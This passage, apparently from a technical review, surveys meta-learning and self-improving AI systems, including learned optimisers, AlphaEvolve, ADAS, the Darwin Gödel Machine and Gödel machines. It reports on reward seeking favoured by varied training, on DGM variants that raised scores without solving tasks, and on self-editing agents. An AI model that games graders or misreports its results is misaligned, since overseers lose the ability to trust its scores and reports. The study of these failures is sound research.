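Even a network that uses its examples may use them only to identify which training task it is facing. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 does this. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines the question in a setting simple enough to calculate the ideal answers. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w, and each example has eight inputs, x, and an output, y = w·x + noise. A transformer, the type of network behind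 large language models, sees up to 16 examples and predicts the output at each step. Its weights stay fixed while it does so, as in RL².

The researchers drew M lists at random and trained the transformer on those tasks only, with fresh examples each time. They then tested it on new lists from the same random source, and compared its predictions with those of two ideal procedures. The first assumes that only the M training tasks exist. It estimates w as a weighted average of the training lists:

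ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²).

Eᵢ is the total squared error of list i on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The second procedure is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line. It allows w to take any value but shrinks it slightly toward zero.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the two procedures can differ. Suppose training contained only lines of slope 1 and slope 3, and the new task has slope 5. The first procedure puts more and more weight on slope 3 as it sees further examples, because slope 3 fits better than slope 1, while the ridge regression estimate approaches 5.

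With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first procedure, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With 1,024 tasks, it did better than the first procedure on new tasks but worse than ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression.

The effect of extra data reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. With fewer tasks, training on more examples of each moved the transformer towards the first procedure and made it worse at new tasks, whereas with more tasks the extra examples moved it towards ridge regression. A team that collected more data for a narrow set of tasks would make transfer worse while its training loss improved.

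The threshold is surprising because, for any finite number of tasks, the first procedure gives the lowest possible training loss, so a perfect outer loop would always arrive at it. The transformer learned new tasks only because it did not fully minimise its objective. Short training does not fully explain this, since a smaller model trained four times longer had the same threshold. Raventós and colleagues suggest that transformers have an implicit preference for the general solution. Explicit weight decay did lower the threshold, though performance suffered. Making a small model wider or deeper raised the threshold, because the extra capacity made it easier to act as if only the training tasks existed. This fits Baxter's rule that a richer choice of procedures requires more tasks.

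The threshold rose fairly slowly as the tasks became harder, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to train on a manageable number of tasks. It was roughly 16,000 tasks for lists of 8 numbers, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, although the space of possible lists grows exponentially. Every new task was still a linear problem with the same kind of inputs and noise, so the experiment shows transfer only within one distribution of tasks. Raventós and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks, which makes it hard to say whether a language model has passed such a threshold.

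### VeLO's thousands of tasks

If transfer depends on breadth, the direct approach is to train on as many kinds of task as possible. Metz and colleagues did this to train VeLO, a learned optimiser. No standard collection of network-training problems existed, so they wrote a program that generates tasks. For each task, it picks a type of network, a dataset, a loss function and settings such as width, depth and activation function. The networks include image classifiers, language models and other learned optimisers. The program can also change how a task behaves, for instance by lowering the numerical precision or using out-of-date gradients. Each outer update combined results from 10,000 to 40,000 tasks, and training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips.

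For each weight matrix in the model being trained, VeLO uses a recurrent network to turn summary statistics into the weights of a tiny second network, which computes the update for each entry. The inputs include the current loss and the fraction of the run completed. VeLO can therefore set its own step sizes and reduce them towards the end, and the user only has to enter the planned number of steps.

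VeLO reached a given training loss faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test problems, and more than four times faster on about half of them. On over 85% of the problems, a single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a more flexible variant of Adam. These problems resembled the training tasks, but VeLO also did well on some kinds of model it had not been trained on, including object detectors and networks that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs.

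VeLO was trained on thousands of varied tasks, but its failures follow from what those tasks had in common. To save computation, the task generator favoured tasks that ran quickly, and few of the networks had even 25 million parameters. Beyond about 500 million parameters, VeLO fell behind tuned optimisers, and on a language model with 8 billion it did worse than an untuned optimiser. The longest training runs had 200,000 steps, and VeLO's advantage shrank as test runs approached that length. Every training run started from random weights, and when VeLO took over a partly trained network, the loss jumped. The training tasks also included no reinforcement learning, and in one test with a simulated four-legged robot, VeLO only taught it to stand still.

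### The retest

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, retested VeLO on four larger problems from an independent benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons: classifying photographs, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting clicks on advertisements and predicting the properties of molecules. They measured how long each optimiser took to reach a set target on each problem. The hand-designed optimisers ran with default settings. An optimiser scores 1 if it was the fastest on all four problems and 0 if it reached no target within the time limit.

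| Optimiser | Training target, by time | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VeLO, given the full number of steps | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, given 75% of that number | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

VeLO's outer loop had trained it to reduce training loss, but Adam won on this measure on all four problems. VeLO reached only one of the four training targets in time. On validation targets, which use data the model has not trained on, VeLO was the best by time and reached three of four. Rezk and colleagues think this may be partly accidental. Several of the problems are prone to overfitting, so an optimiser that fits the training data less thoroughly can do better on new data. VeLO also takes longer per step, so it completes fewer steps in the time allowed and in effect stops early.

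They also dispute that VeLO needs no tuning, because its results depended on the number of steps it was given as input. It reached the training target for advertisement clicks only with the smaller number, and for molecules only with the larger one. This criticism seems a little harsh, because the Adam variants also follow a schedule with a planned length, which Rezk and colleagues set to 75% of the benchmark's suggested number of steps. But VeLO still required this choice, even though its main selling point was that it would remove such choices.

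Four problems are too few to rank optimisers precisely, and the original paper found that VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six problems from an early version of the same benchmark. Still, the retest undermines the case for such a large training run, which is worthwhile only if the optimiser then saves time on a great many problems unlike those it trained on. On the four retested problems, untuned Adam reduced the training loss faster than VeLO did.

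### Celo2's four tasks

Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2 on only four tiny image tasks. In each, a small, simple network classified pictures of digits, house numbers, clothes or everyday objects. These tasks had almost no variety compared with those from VeLO's generator, yet Celo2 transferred to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

Part of the explanation is that Celo2 is restricted in what it can learn. Its learned part is a tiny network that computes a number for each weight in the model, based on current and past gradients. Earlier learned optimisers used that number directly as the update. Celo2 first divides all the numbers for a weight matrix by their root mean square (the square root of the average of their squares):

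update = −η × d / RMS(d),

where d is the network's output and η is a step size that the user chooses. Suppose the outputs for two weights are 0.003 and −0.004. Their root mean square is about 0.0035, so the normalised values are 0.85 and −1.13. If a much larger model drives the outputs up to 3 and −4, the normalised values are exactly the same. An unfamiliar model can still lead Celo2 to step in a poor direction, but it cannot make the steps a thousand times too long. During outer training, the normalisation also prevents the rule from fitting the step sizes that happen to suit four tiny networks.

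Moudgil and colleagues measured the effect of normalisation on a language model with 30 million parameters, using a simpler version of Celo2. The validation loss was 3.961 without normalisation and 3.812 with it. Adding normalisation only after outer training gave 3.992, so the rule has to be trained with it.

Randomly rescaling the network's weights made a bigger difference. At the start of each training task, the program multiplies all the weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, which changes the size of the gradients. Without this step, the loss was 4.417. Although the four datasets covered very little, the rescaling made the training broad in one respect, because it covered six orders of magnitude in a property that varies greatly between models.

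The comparison with VeLO needs qualifying because Celo2 had to be tuned, whereas VeLO sets its own step size, weight decay and schedule in one run. For Celo2, the researchers tried seven step sizes and three strengths of weight decay, and they set the schedule for lowering the step size by hand. The best step size was 0.000464 for the language model with 30 million parameters, 0.0002 for the one with 124 million and 0.00002 for the largest. An earlier version of Celo learned its own schedule and failed on large problems, so Celo2 transfers well partly because it no longer uses a learned schedule.

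Much of Celo2's performance also comes from hand-designed components. The full version passes the learned update through the same step that Muon uses to even out an update's strength across directions, and it uses Adam for embeddings and one-dimensional parameters. On the model with 124 million parameters, Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a variant of Celo2 that differed only in using the learned update in place of momentum, a running average of past gradients. The Celo2 variant was ahead for most of the run, but the final losses were nearly equal, at 3.35588 for Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon.

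The language models were also not fully held out, because Moudgil and colleagues chose the normalisation, the size of the learned network and one of its averaging constants by comparing results on the 30-million-parameter language model. The outer loop trained only on small pictures, but the researchers' design choices acted as a further loop around it that used language modelling. This objection does not apply to the tests on ImageNet photographs or on three Atari games. In the games, Celo2 kept up with a well-tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at a much lower score. Neither Celo2 nor VeLO had trained on reinforcement learning.

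The optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* reached a similar result with different restrictions. It can only mix averages of past gradients, but unlike Celo2 it sets its own step size. It chooses the mix and the step size separately for each group of up to 256 weights. Outer training used four networks of under 10,000 parameters each and took less than one hour on a graphics processor. The rule then trained small language, vision and graph models, and had the best accuracy in seven of nine comparisons on graph data. However, Adam and the other baselines ran at default settings, and Adam also trained the embeddings and output layers in the main language tests. The results are therefore good evidence that a heavily restricted rule can transfer, but weaker evidence that it beats a tuned optimiser.

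### When breadth matters

VeLO's recurrent network has more than a million weights, while Celo2's learned part has only a few hundred. In Baxter's terms, VeLO's outer loop searched a far more complex range of procedures, so it needed many more tasks to select one reliably. Normalisation narrows the choice further by treating rules that differ only in scale as equivalent. Label shuffling also narrows it, but through the training tasks, by ruling out solutions that tie a class to a fixed label. Both methods rely on the designers knowing in advance what should make no difference on a new task.

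Where designers have less of this knowledge, the outer loop has to learn it from the tasks. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used an outer loop to find the rule by which reinforcement-learning agents learn from experience. Agents using the rule also learn to make predictions, and the outer loop, not the designers, determined what these predictions mean. Some predicted large upcoming rewards, and others predicted how random the agent's future choices would be.

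The first version, Disco57, outperformed hand-designed rules on Atari games and also worked on benchmarks it had not trained on, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a second version, Disco103, did better still after training on a more diverse set of environments. Environments are the outer loop's data. Oh and colleagues conclude that automated methods that improve with more data and compute may in future lead the design of such algorithms.

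These results are compatible with Celo2's. Gradient descent has been studied for decades, so designers can build in much of what a good optimiser needs, and four tasks are enough to learn the small remainder. Much less is known about what a reinforcement-learning agent should predict, so more has to be learned, and that requires more varied tasks. Unlike task variety, built-in structure helps only where the designers' assumptions hold, and it limits what the outer loop can find. Celo2's closeness to Muon may be an example of this.

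### What varied training selects for

Varied training tasks rule out solutions that work on only a few of them, but they favour any solution that works on most of them, which need not be an ability to learn. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework published by Van der Weij and colleagues in December 2026, predicts that if total compute stays the same, more varied reinforcement learning should favour strategies in AI models that work across environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, which means aiming at whatever the grader will score highly instead of at what the task was meant to achieve.

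Training across many environments can favour a general procedure over a trick that works in only one. Suppose the trick adds 1 point of reward in its one environment, while working out what the grader rewards adds 0.5 points in every environment. If the model trains only in the environment where the trick works, the trick adds twice as much reward, so training strengthens it more. If training is spread evenly over ten environments, the trick adds only 0.1 points on average, while working out what the grader rewards still adds 0.5.

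Neighbouring work supports the general approach, though not this particular prediction. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to reinforcement learning. The equation divides the change in the average level of a trait into two parts:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄.

In biology, z is an individual's level of the trait, w is its number of offspring and w̄ is the average of w. The first part is selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The second part is transmission, which covers changes in the trait between parent and offspring. In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs take the place of individuals, and those that earn more reward become more common.

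The researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked features of its internal activity. They altered only the layers after the ones they measured, so the equation's transmission part was zero. Over 20 updates, the equation accurately described how the features changed. A feature can therefore become more common because it tends to accompany correct answers, even though the reward doesn't measure it.

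Shuffled labels, random rescaling and new environments all work by breaking a link between success and some accidental feature of the tasks. One concern is that they don't break the link between success and the presence of a grader, because every new training environment has one.

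## Automated system design read as a pair of nested loops

The outer loops described so far change numbers, such as a network's starting weights or an optimiser's weights. Engineers also automate system design choices, including training settings, network architecture and, more recently, the code that an AI agent runs. Here, an inner loop uses a design, and an outer loop changes the design based on the results.

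For hyperparameters, the settings that ordinary training leaves fixed, the match with meta-learning is exact. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, wrote both as the same problem:

choose λ to minimise E(w(λ), λ), where w(λ) minimises L(w, λ).

In hyperparameter search, λ is the list of settings, L is the error on the training data and E is the error on separate validation data. In meta-learning, L and E are sums over many tasks, and λ is whatever the tasks share. Hyperparameter search aims to produce one good model, after which λ is no longer needed, whereas meta-learning aims to produce λ itself, and the models trained along the way can be discarded.

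As in MAML, the weights after a fixed number of training steps, T, stand in for the ideal w(λ). Franceschi and colleagues proved that as T grows, the best λ for the T-step problem approaches the best λ for the original one. Among other conditions, the proof requires the inner problem to have a single solution for each λ. With large neural networks, the inner problem usually has many solutions, and training may end at one that does poorly on the validation data.

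Three newer systems use language models to write or edit code. AlphaEvolve edits programs, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) writes new agents, and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that edits itself. The table lists them beside older search methods.

| | Hyperparameter and architecture search | AlphaEvolve | ADAS | DGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the outer loop changes | Training settings or network shape | Marked blocks of a program | The code of a task agent | The agent's own code |
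| Update | Gradient steps, or trial and selection | Language models propose edits to earlier programs | A fixed meta agent writes a new agent | A chosen agent edits itself |
| Inner loop | Training a network | Running the program, which may itself be a search | Answering questions | Solving coding tasks |
| Score | Validation error | Any function the user supplies | Accuracy or a similar measure | Share of tasks solved |
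| Horizon | One training run, often shortened | One run, for example 1,000 seconds | One attempt per question | One attempt per task, with a time limit |
| Tasks | Usually one dataset | One problem, or many inputs to one program | Questions from one benchmark | Up to 200 software issues, or 50 exercises |

### Evolving programs

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google DeepMind that needs two things from its user: a starting program with the editable parts marked, and a function that scores any version of it. The system picks a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with edits, and the system applies them, then runs, scores and stores the new program. It runs easy tests first, so weak candidates fail before they use up time on hard ones. The database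 keeps a varied population as well as the best performers.

The matrix multiplication result shows the nesting most clearly. Strassen's method of 1969 takes 49 multiplications of single numbers to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a better method indirectly, by evolving a program that looks for such methods by gradient descent with Adam. Over 15 rounds of edits, it changed the program's optimiser, initial values and loss, and added random noise. The score was the lowest number of multiplications the program found, together with the share of random starts that reached it. One evolved version found a method for complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications, the first such improvement in 56 years. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this approach "meta-search". The approach closely resembles a learned optimiser, except that the outer loop writes the optimiser as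 readable code.

AlphaEvolve has uses on both sides of the distinction that Franceschi and colleagues drew. In mathematics, the goal is a valid construction, so the program that finds it doesn't need to work on anything else. Other uses need a reusable rule. Google wanted one for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit its chips, so Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use, evolved the rule on half of them and tested it on the rest. The evolved rule made the multiplications 23% faster on average than the rule written by experts, and cut the training time of Google's Gemini model by 1%.

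### Designing agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides the problem into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. The search space is computer code, which in principle covers every possible agent. The search algorithm, Meta Agent Search, uses a meta agent that runs on GPT-4 and never changes. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores, describes a new idea, writes the code for it, and checks twice that the idea is new. The algorithm then tests the resulting task agent, which runs on the weaker GPT-3.5, and adds it to the archive.

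After 30 iterations, the best agent for multilingual school mathematics scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent. In reading comprehension, the scores were 79.4 and 65.8 out of 100. The gains on a broad knowledge test and on graduate-level science were only three or four points, about the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer those questions, and no arrangement of prompts can supply it.

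Hu and colleagues also used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. It is the only one of their tests where the task agent clearly has to learn something new within each task. They used 20 puzzles for the search and another 60 for the test. The best agent from the search solved 13.7% of the test puzzles (about eight), and the best hand-designed agent solved 8.0% (about five). But they picked their top agents by test score, so the 60 puzzles were no longer fully held out.

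El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether the meta agent learns from its archive. They ran the search with the meta agent seeing every earlier design (as in ADAS), only the seven starting designs, or the seven best designs so far. Averaged over four benchmarks, the best agents scored 52.2%, 55.9% and 55.2% respectively on test questions, compared with 49.0% for the best starting design. The search therefore did worse when the meta agent saw all of its own designs than when it saw none of them. When it sees only the starting designs, each attempt is independent, so the outer loop makes many attempts and keeps the best one.

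AlphaEvolve gives the opposite result. When Novikov and colleagues fed it the same initial program every time, it did clearly worse on both problems they tested. An archive alone does not make an outer loop cumulative, but it is hard to say which difference between the two systems matters, because they differ in their problems, the number of attempts and how they choose which earlier work to show.

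### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed the separate meta agent. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The DGM replaces proof with testing on two benchmarks: SWE-bench, where an agent resolves real issues in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages.

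1. Start the archive with one simple agent. It consists of a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Test it and record its score.
2. Choose a parent from the archive at random, with the odds favouring agents that have high scores and few children.
3. Give another model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. The model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
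4. Have the parent carry out the request on its own code. The result is a new agent, its child.
5. Test the child on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the top two takes another 140.
6. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Go back to step 2, stopping after 80 children.

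The probability of choosing agent i in step 2 is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ),

where αᵢ is its score between 0 and 1 and nᵢ is the number of its children that can edit code. For example, suppose the archive holds an agent that scores 50% and has four such children, one that scores 40% and has none, and one that scores 20% and has none. Their chances are 24%, 65% and 11%. The best agent has already had several attempts, so the runner-up is the likeliest choice, and the weakest still has a chance.

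The changes were the kind a software engineer might make. The agent gained a tool that replaces a single piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a task and using a model to pick the best one.

### Scores and ablations

To find out which parts mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
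|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked by April 2025 scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. The DGM thus roughly matched a good human design that used the same language model.

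More than half of the improvement did not depend on self-editing. When the starting agent made every edit, as the fixed meta agent does in ADAS, scores still rose by 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Self-editing added the rest, but the comparison is not quite even because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000 each.

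Removing the archive reduced performance the most. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Without an archive, an agent made worse by a bad edit has to make the next edit.

Polyglot runs cost much less, so Zhang and colleagues could repeat them. Three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These repeats suggest that the main Polyglot result was not luck, but they don't test the ablation results.

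### Overfitting and horizon in design loops

Any outer loop that keeps what scores well can overfit the tasks it uses for scoring, whether it changes weights or code. The best DGM agent for Polyglot scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were not easier for it. The gain was 24 points on those tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark, which includes them. El and colleagues saw a similar gap when the meta agent worked from the best designs so far. On the broad knowledge test, its best agents averaged 76.6% on the questions used for the search and 65.8% on new ones. On new graduate-level science questions, they did slightly worse than the best starting design.

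The number of tasks can also overstate their variety, as with miniImageNet's millions of combinations. The 200 SWE-bench tasks come from only three software projects, 153 of them from the web framework Django. Results on other benchmarks give better evidence. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot made only a small gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

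A score can also mislead more directly. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, the company that helped develop the system, reports that some variants raised their score without solving the problem.

Automated system design also depends on the horizon. For many of its mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs that had 1,000 seconds to improve on the best construction so far. Early in a run, the best-scoring programs made large gains from a poor start, while later ones were good at refining constructions that were already strong. Neither kind would suit the whole job, but AlphaEvolve used them in sequence, each starting where the last one stopped. This partly avoids short-horizon bias, much as ELO does by resuming saved runs.

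The DGM has a comparable problem across generations. An agent's score measures its current performance, but its value to the search also depends on its descendants. Always editing the best agent so far is like the greedy schedule of Wu and colleagues, which minimised the loss after the next step, and both did worse in the end.

### Where the analogy strains

Design loops have no gradient because code can't be varied smoothly the way a step size can. Part of a code edit is usually a broken program, and nearly half of the DGM's children could not edit code at all. The convergence proof of Franceschi and colleagues doesn't apply, because it needs a score that varies smoothly with λ. The results on exploding meta-gradients don't apply either. The guarantee that PES is unbiased also fails to carry over, because it relies on random perturbations that average to zero, while a language model's suggestions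 lean towards what it has seen in other people's code. The findings that transfer are those about which designs get the best score, such as short-horizon bias and memorisation, because they hold however the outer loop searches.

The language model also stays frozen. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that update the model from those that update the scaffold around it (its prompts, memory, tools and control logic). ADAS and the DGM update only the scaffold. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) similarly describes AlphaEvolve as working "entirely at inference time", without training the model on the target problem. In RL², by contrast, the outer loop started from random weights and built the whole ability to learn. Baxter's sample sizes and the task thresholds of Raventós and colleagues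 apply to procedures built that way, so we cannot use them to determine how many coding tasks a DGM needs. Pretraining has already supplied most of the skill, and a few dozen tasks may be enough to find a better way to use it.

This makes the final score a poor measure of what the outer loop contributed. A fair comparison runs both designs on the same model. Zhang and colleagues did this with several models, and the results varied widely. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, against 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues read both results as signs of generality, but the second suggests that much of the Polyglot gain came from fixing weaknesses particular to o3-mini. Pretraining also complicates the idea of a held-out task,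 because a task that is new to the outer loop can already be familiar to the model. Zhang and colleagues consider SWE-bench likely to be in the training data of such models.

A third difference is the number of outer steps. An outer loop that trains weights can make hundreds of thousands of updates. Meta Agent Search made 25 or 30 and the DGM 80, though AlphaEvolve draws thousands of samples from its models. Wu and colleagues exposed short-horizon bias by optimising the outer score thoroughly, and a loop that stops after 80 edits may stop too early to show such a failure. Not finding it in a short run is therefore weak evidence that a long run would avoid it. A short run can still overfit, because each edit can draw on far more information than a single number. In the DGM, the model that proposes improvements on SWE-bench is even given the hidden tests for the failed task. Zhang and colleagues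 read the logs and edits and found no sign of hard-coded answers.

Test scores are noisy, so selecting the highest-scoring agents can make a search appear to progress when it has not. If a run yields 40 agents that each have a 40% chance of solving any one of 60 tasks, the highest score will average about 54%, even though no agent is better than the others. A gradient-based outer loop can average out such noise over many small steps, but a design loop cannot take small steps, so it has to retest its winners, preferably on new tasks. The DGM's extra 140 tasks partly serve this purpose. El and colleagues list other sources of randomness; for example, one lucky early result can redirect the rest of a search. They could run each version only three times. Differences of a few points between design loops should therefore carry much less weight than the same differences between learned optimisers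 tested over many runs.

Finally, whereas MAML's outer update follows the same formula throughout, the DGM uses the same program to solve the tasks and to edit its own code, so every edit changes the editor. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA, a closely related agent, as collapsing the distinction between the meta agent and its target. Because the editor changes, results that assume a fixed outer rule are not guaranteed to hold for the DGM, and the failure of the version without an archive shows what can go wrong. But a hand-written outer loop still surrounds the self-editing agent. Zhang and colleagues fixed the archive, the formula for choosing parents, the tests, the language models and the prompt that asks for improvements. Lessons from meta-learning about selection apply to this outer loop.

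### Why the tests have to be coding tasks

The DGM has no test of how good an agent is at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that an agent that gets better at coding should get better at editing itself, since editing its own code is a coding task. The two jobs do look alike, because in both the agent receives a description of a problem and a folder of code to change, and a more precise editing tool helps with either.

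If the benchmark measured translation instead of coding, a higher score would no longer imply a better improver. Adding advice on idioms to the prompt would raise the score without making the agent better at editing code. The system might still produce better translators, but the improver would stay the same, as in ADAS. It could even get worse, since an edit that weakened the coding tools would not lower the score as long as the agent could still edit code at all. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the same point: recursive improvement in the DGM depends on coding performance and self-modification ability rising together.

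The evidence that agents that are better at coding tasks are also better at editing agents is mixed. In the full DGM on SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children could edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit, which suggests that later agents were more reliable editors. However, the figure was also 32.5% without the archive, even though agents edited themselves in that version. The Polyglot results raise further doubt, because the large gain appeared with o3-mini, which the agents used for the tests, and hardly at all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they used to edit themselves. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the final agent scored 33.3% on the benchmark and the starting agent 32.0%. A more direct test would have the first and last agents each edit the same set of agents, and then compare the children.

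Later work has examined the assumption more closely. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) report a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. Their system estimates each agent's potential from the results of its descendants and uses the estimate to decide which agents to edit, which in effect lengthens the horizon from one generation to several. The paper reports that the system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot while using less processor time. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) observes that most progress since the DGM has come from changes to the archive and to the choice of which agents to test or edit. The DGM could not edit these parts of the outer loop.

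## Systems that edit their own improvement procedure

The DGM edits its own code, but it cannot edit the prompt used to request improvements or the formula used to choose parents, so these limit what it can become. Engineers could add another loop to tune them, but that loop would also have a fixed design. *Hyperagents* describes this as an infinite regress, in which each added loop moves the limit up a level without removing it.

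Extra levels can still help when they take little computation. As Chandra and colleagues added levels to their stack of step-size tuners, the top-level setting mattered less. With agents, each level multiplies the number of tasks needed for a test. If scoring one agent takes 60 tasks, and a meta agent has to produce 50 agents before anyone can judge it, then scoring one meta agent takes 3,000 tasks. Scoring a third-level agent that produces 50 meta agents takes 150,000.

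A self-referential system avoids the extra levels by applying its improvement procedure to itself. Deciding which edits to keep is then difficult, because a bad edit can also damage the improvement procedure.

### Rewriting only on proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set the strictest rule, the requirement of proof that the DGM later replaced with testing. The Gödel machine starts with a problem solver, which acts in an environment and receives rewards, and a proof searcher. It also stores axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the rewards and the possible behaviour of the environment. Its utility is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

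u = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) ],

where t is the present step and T the last. The proof searcher works through possible rewrites and proofs until it proves that

u(rewrite now) > u(carry on unchanged).

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. It only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

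The rule compares a single rewrite with leaving the machine unchanged, but it is not greedy. An unchanged machine keeps searching, so the utility of leaving it unchanged already includes any better rewrite it might find later. A proof that the current rewrite is better therefore shows that it is also better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality, and it holds for a given utility function as long as the axioms are consistent. Because future reward depends on all later rewrites, the proof also covers the current rewrite's effect on the machine's ability to make them. This ends the regress of meta-levels, which Schmidhuber describes as "collapsed into one".

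A Gödel machine must ignore every useful rewrite whose benefit it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also miss proofs that take too long to find. For agents built on language models, a more immediate obstacle is the lack of suitable axioms, since nobody can derive from first principles that a new editing tool will help a language model fix more bugs. Later systems therefore test their edits instead of proving them useful. They lose the Gödel machine's protection against greedy edits, because a test score measures what an agent can do now, while the Gödel machine's utility covers everything that a rewrite leads to.

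*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the Gödel machine and the DGM as processes that one unchanging program could simulate, provided that the resources they draw on, such as the language model and the test feedback, stay fixed. Under those conditions, self-editing makes a system faster and better at using its resources, but does not expand the class of problems it can solve in principle. A proof that a rewrite raises utility does not show that the system can now solve a previously undecidable task.

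### Running an improver on itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, applied language models to this kind of self-improvement. It starts from a short "seed improver", a program that takes another program and a function for scoring it. The improver prompts a language model several times for a better version and returns the one that scores highest. Zelikman and colleagues then ran the improver on its own code.

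This requires a score for improvers, which they call the meta-utility. For an improver I, it is

Û(I) = the average score, over a set of tasks, of the programs that I produces.

Each round then runs the current improver on itself, with the meta-utility as the goal:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(Û, Iₜ₋₁).

On a small set of tasks, the improved improver wrote better programs than the seed improver. Zelikman and colleagues do not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same and only the code around it changes.

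STOP scores an improver by the programs it produces, whereas the DGM scores an agent by the tasks it solves itself. STOP's tasks therefore don't need to resemble code editing. If the task were translation, an improver would score well by producing good translation programs, whether or not it could translate. STOP still assumes that an improver that is good at improving task programs is also good at improving improvers. It also needs more computation, because every score requires a complete search on each task.

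In later systems, whole agents edit themselves. Ren and colleagues describe Gödel Agent, which changes its own code in memory while it runs, and Live-SWE-agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a software issue.

### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* was published by Meta in March 2026 and revised in November. The researchers, who include two of the DGM's developers, wanted a system that could improve its improvement procedure even when its tasks have nothing to do with coding. A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains a task agent and a meta agent, and the meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

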